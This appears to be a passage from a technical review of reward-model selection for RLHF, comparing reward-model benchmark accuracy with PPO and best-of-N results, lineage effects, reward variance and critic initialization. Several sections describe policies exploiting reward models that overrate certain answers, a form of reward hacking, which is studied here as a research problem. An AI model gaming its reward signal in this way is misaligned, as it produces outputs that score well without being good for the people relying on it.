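| Tülu 3 SFT | Skywork | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
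| Tülu 3 SFT | Tülu, flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |

The nine reward models in the first three rows started from a Tülu checkpoint and trained on data that included the Tülu pairs. Once a reward model was moderately accurate, further accuracy didn't improve the policy. The reward models' benchmark scores range over 19 points, but the policies trained against them all finished within 1.2 points of each other. The policy trained against the lowest-scoring reward model scored 60.2, and the one trained against the highest-scoring reward model scored 59.8.

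The three reward models started from Llama Instruct checkpoints score highest on the benchmark and in best-of-N sampling, but PPO against them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. One reward model trained on deliberately flipped labels scored 42.0 on the benchmark and produced a policy as good as the best of those three. Across the 14 models trained without flipped labels, benchmark score has a correlation of about 0.7 with best-of-N score and about −0.7 with policy score.

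Some of these reward models differ only in their starting checkpoint. Among those trained on the Tülu pairs for one epoch at the same learning rate, two that started from Tülu SFT led to policies scoring 59.5 and 60.3, and one that started from Llama Instruct led to a policy scoring 56.4. Among those trained on both datasets with the same settings, one that started from Tülu SFT led to a score of 60.4, and two that started from Llama Instruct led to 54.5 and 55.8. Policies scored 3 to 6 points higher when the reward model started from Tülu SFT. Repeated runs with identical settings differ by 0.8 and 1.3 points, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

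The pattern also holds on the original RewardBench, where the reward models started from Llama Instruct scored 88.6 to 89.3 and the nine started from Tülu scored 76.2 to 85.9.

Starting from a matching checkpoint didn't make up for unsuitable data. The two reward models that started from Tülu SFT and trained only on Skywork pairs, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO runs, led to policies scoring 57.0 and 58.5. That drop is smaller than the one from the Llama Instruct starts, and Malik and colleagues describe the starting checkpoint as having the stronger effect.

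### Why picking answers and training on scores can disagree

In best-of-N sampling, only the order of the scores matters, and the reward model chooses among answers that the policy already writes. An answer $y$ that the policy writes with probability $p(y)$ can win only if it appears among the $N$ samples, so its probability of being the final answer is at most

$$N \cdot p(y).$$

If a reward model badly overrates an answer that the policy produces once in 10,000 samples, best-of-16 sampling returns that answer at most 0.16% of the time.

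PPO has no such limit. At the optimum of its objective, the trained policy's probabilities $q$ for two answers satisfy

$$\frac{q(y)}{q(y')} = \frac{p(y)}{p(y')}\, e^{(r(y)-r(y'))/k},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $k$ the weight of the drift penalty. With $k = 0.05$, an answer that scores one point higher than another has its odds multiplied by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The overrated answer would almost completely take over. Real training stops far short of this optimum, but it moves in that direction, and each step makes the policy more likely to write whatever the reward model overrates.

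A reward model can therefore rank the policy's current answers well but still be unreliable on the answers that training moves the policy towards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes this happening with Anthropic's 2022 assistant. The team scored the policy with both the reward model used in training and a separate one. The two models' scores agreed early on, but at high rewards the training model scored the policy too highly. Larger reward models were much less prone to this.

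Unlike best-of-N, PPO depends on the size of score differences, so the gap might arise because the reward models started from Llama Instruct scored answers on a smaller scale. The gap persisted when Malik and colleagues also tried a penalty weight of 0.0325, but that strengthens the reward relative to the penalty by only about 50%, which wouldn't make up for a large difference in scale.

### Whether lineage is the cause

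Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should share its policy's lineage, and that developers should apply a top reward model's recipe to their own checkpoint instead of downloading the finished model. Llama 2's developers also matched the two, so that the reward model would have the same knowledge as the policy. Missing knowledge can't easily explain Malik and colleagues' results, because Tülu and Llama Instruct share a pretrained base and the reward models started from Llama Instruct were the best at picking among the policy's answers. The mismatch must therefore come from what happened after pretraining.

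The reward model doesn't have to start from exactly the same checkpoint as the policy. Reward models that started from the final Tülu checkpoint worked about as well for the SFT policy as those that started from the SFT checkpoint.

The experiment's main weakness is that it uses only one policy. Its results could come from a mismatch between reward model and policy or, more simply, from Llama Instruct starts making reward models that PPO exploits easily, whatever the policy. Separating the two explanations would take a second policy, ideally Llama Instruct itself, trained against both kinds of reward model. If lineage is the cause, the Llama Instruct starts should give better results with that policy. The experiment also covers only Llama 3.1 descendants, because Malik and colleagues restricted it to reward models with the policy's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

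They had a reward model that started from a base checkpoint, with a benchmark score of 64.9, but trained no policy against it. The Tülu SFT policy was fine-tuned from the same Llama base, and a reward model started from that base carries no post-training from another company. If another company's post-training is what harms the policy, a policy trained against this reward model should score near 60, since even a Tülu start with a benchmark score of 49.8 led to a policy scoring that well. If the reward model must share the policy's own post-training for the policy to do well, the policy should score lower.

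*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) suggests that base starts are at least workable. Its English reward model started from LLaMA 7B, and its Chinese one from a version pretrained further on Chinese text. Neither checkpoint had been through SFT, although the policies had. Human judges preferred the PPO-trained English policy to its SFT starting point on 62% of harmlessness prompts and preferred the SFT model on 5%. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%. The paper didn't test a reward model started from an SFT checkpoint, so it doesn't show which start is better.

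The chat template is another possible cause. Tülu 3 labels speakers with ordinary text and ends an answer with the end-of-text token, while Llama 3.1 Instruct uses special header tokens and an end-of-turn token. Malik and colleagues don't report which template their reward models or PPO runs used. If the reward models started from Llama Instruct were trained with the Llama template but received the Tülu policy's tokens unchanged during PPO, they would have scored answers in an unfamiliar format, possibly at an unfamiliar last token. They would still have done well in best-of-N if that code formatted the answers correctly, which is the pattern in the table.

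No published evidence shows that a template error occurred. The Skywork-only models also led to weaker policies despite starting from Tülu SFT, so a template error couldn't explain every weaker result. Scoring a few hundred answers in both formats and comparing the rankings would show whether there was an error.

### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a more general reason why the best reward model depends on the policy. Training can only learn from differences in score between answers that the policy actually writes to the same prompt. They measure these differences by the reward variance, which is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy:

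$$\operatorname{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\right].$$

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective* proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $\operatorname{Var}[r]^{-1/3}$, where $\operatorname{Var}[r]$ is the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's answers at the start of training. If the variance is eight times smaller, this minimum time doubles. The bound applies to the true quality of the answers as well as to the reward model's scores, and it holds however accurate the reward model is. A reward model can order every answer correctly and still train the policy slowly if it gives almost equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. In best-of-N sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

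The proof that the best reward model varies with the policy uses two excellent answers and two reward models. Each reward model gives a high score to a different one of the answers and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes the first answer but almost never the second learns quickly from the reward model that favors the first, and barely at all from the other. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes the second answer but almost never the first. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable weight for every possible answer.

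Razin and colleagues then tested the idea on real language models by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy against several reward models, using a high-quality public reward model in place of human judgement. They rescaled each reward model's scores to the same overall spread, so the variance shows roughly what share of that spread lies between answers to the same prompt. The variance was 0.63 for a reward model trained only on pairs of the policy's own answers and 0.31 for one trained only on other models' answers. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.11, and the policy improved more slowly with it than with less accurate ones.

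After half a pass over the training prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the policy's improvement. The correlation was −0.51 for accuracy on other models' answers and 0.94 for a measure combining variance with accuracy. Every trained reward model in this experiment started from the policy's own SFT checkpoint, so the differences came from the preference data. This agrees with the PPO experiment, where Skywork-only data gave weak results despite a matching starting checkpoint.

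In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies against four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that gave the best results differed between policies and wasn't always the most accurate one. The least accurate reward model had the highest reward variance for every policy, and its scores rose fastest during training, but the policies' true quality didn't rise accordingly. High variance helps only when the scores are reasonably accurate.

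The models in these runs used their own chat templates where they had one, so a template error probably doesn't explain why the order changes. The results show that the best choice of reward model depends on the policy, but the four reward models differ in family, size and data, so the results don't establish that shared lineage is the reason.

Low reward variance could explain why the reward models started from Llama Instruct did well in best-of-N sampling but badly in PPO, if they ranked the Tülu policy's answers correctly but with small gaps between scores. Reward models slightly favor their own lineage, so one started from Llama Instruct might give its highest scores to answers that the Tülu policy seldom writes. The best-of-N test that Malik and colleagues ran produced 16 scored answers per prompt, which is enough to calculate the variance for all 17 reward models, but nobody has published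 that calculation.

### Related results since

There seems to be no published replication of the lineage result, but two later projects are relevant to parts of it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of several sizes for training a 7B policy. The largest, a 72B model, led to the best score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended chat, even after a correction for style. Training against the 7B reward model made the policy's answers longer, while their length stayed much more stable with the 72B one.

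A 72B reward model can't start as a copy of a 7B policy or any of its ancestors, so its success shows that the two models don't need to share a starting checkpoint, and that size can matter more than an exact match. *Nemotron-Cascade* also found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a higher ArenaHard score, and attributed much of the difference to how easily a policy could exploit each reward model.

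*DR Tulu* (2025) varies the policy's starting point instead. The project trained models to research questions with search tools, using a language model as the judge during training. A policy that skipped SFT earned a higher training reward than one that had undergone it, but did worse in the final evaluation. Among runs from the same starting policy, gains in reward usually predicted gains in the final scores. The team conjectures that different models exploit a reward in different ways. For example, a judge may rely on superficial features when all of a weak policy's answers are poor. The reward came from a written judgement rather than a reward head, but this is another case in which the same source of reward worked better for one starting policy than for another.

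### Starting the value network from the reward model

In PPO, the starting checkpoint can also reach the policy by a more direct route. PPO trains a second network beside the policy, called the value network or critic, which predicts at every token how much reward the rest of the answer will earn. The policy then learns from the difference between the actual and predicted reward. In the simplest version, the advantage of the token at position $t$ is

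$$A_t = R_t - V_t,$$

where $R_t$ is the total reward from that point on, including drift penalties, and $V_t$ is the critic's prediction. If an answer earns 4.0 and the critic predicted 3.6, the advantage is 0.4, and training makes the token slightly more likely.

The critic often starts as a copy of the trained reward model, since that model already has a single output and has learned something about quality. Huang and colleagues do this because it can give the policy better gradients early in training and reduce drift. This limits which checkpoints the reward model can start from, because the critic must predict a value for each of the policy's tokens and so needs the policy's tokenizer. A reward model started from Qwen can score a Llama policy's finished text, but it can't easily become that policy's critic. The critic also trains throughout PPO, so a larger one takes more compute, which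 is partly why InstructGPT's reward model was small.

The copied network is a poor critic at first, because reward training uses only the score at the last token and leaves the earlier scores mostly negative. Suppose such a critic predicts −4 near the start of the answer above. The advantage there would be 8 instead of 0.4, and before any rescaling, PPO would strongly reinforce tokens of ordinary quality. During PPO, the critic learns to predict the final reward at every token and becomes like a reward model for unfinished answers.

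Experiments give conflicting results on how much the critic's starting checkpoint matters. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) compares critics started from the reward model and from the SFT checkpoint. The critic started from the reward model had larger errors for the first few iterations, as expected from those early-token scores. After about 20 iterations its errors were consistently lower, and the policy earned higher rewards. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* makes the same comparison and reports that both critics converged to similar results. Neither comparison shows that the critic's starting checkpoint changes how people judge the final policy.

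Both projects trained the critic for a while before updating the policy. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* recommends this because it made training more stable. It should also reduce the effect of the critic's starting checkpoint, since the critic has time to learn its new task before the policy changes.

That team also found that its reward models reached nearly full accuracy after 200 of 1,000 training steps, but PPO runs that began from the 200-step model gave unsatisfactory results. They conclude that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a reward model. Their setup also used the reward model to initialize the critic, so it isn't clear whether the problem came from the rewards or from the critic's initialization.

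Newer pipelines often avoid the connection. The PPO baseline in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) starts its critic from the policy's checkpoint. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, gives a full-size critic one epoch of training before the policy's first update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic and compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains.

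Razin and colleagues used methods without a critic, including GRPO, and still found that the best reward model changed with the policy, so the critic can't be the only reason. It could still account for part of the Llama Instruct result if those PPO runs copied the critic from the reward model, because both networks would then have started from the other lineage's weights. Repeating the runs with GRPO, or with every critic started from the Tülu SFT checkpoint, would show how much of the 3-to-6-point gap comes from the reward model's scores.
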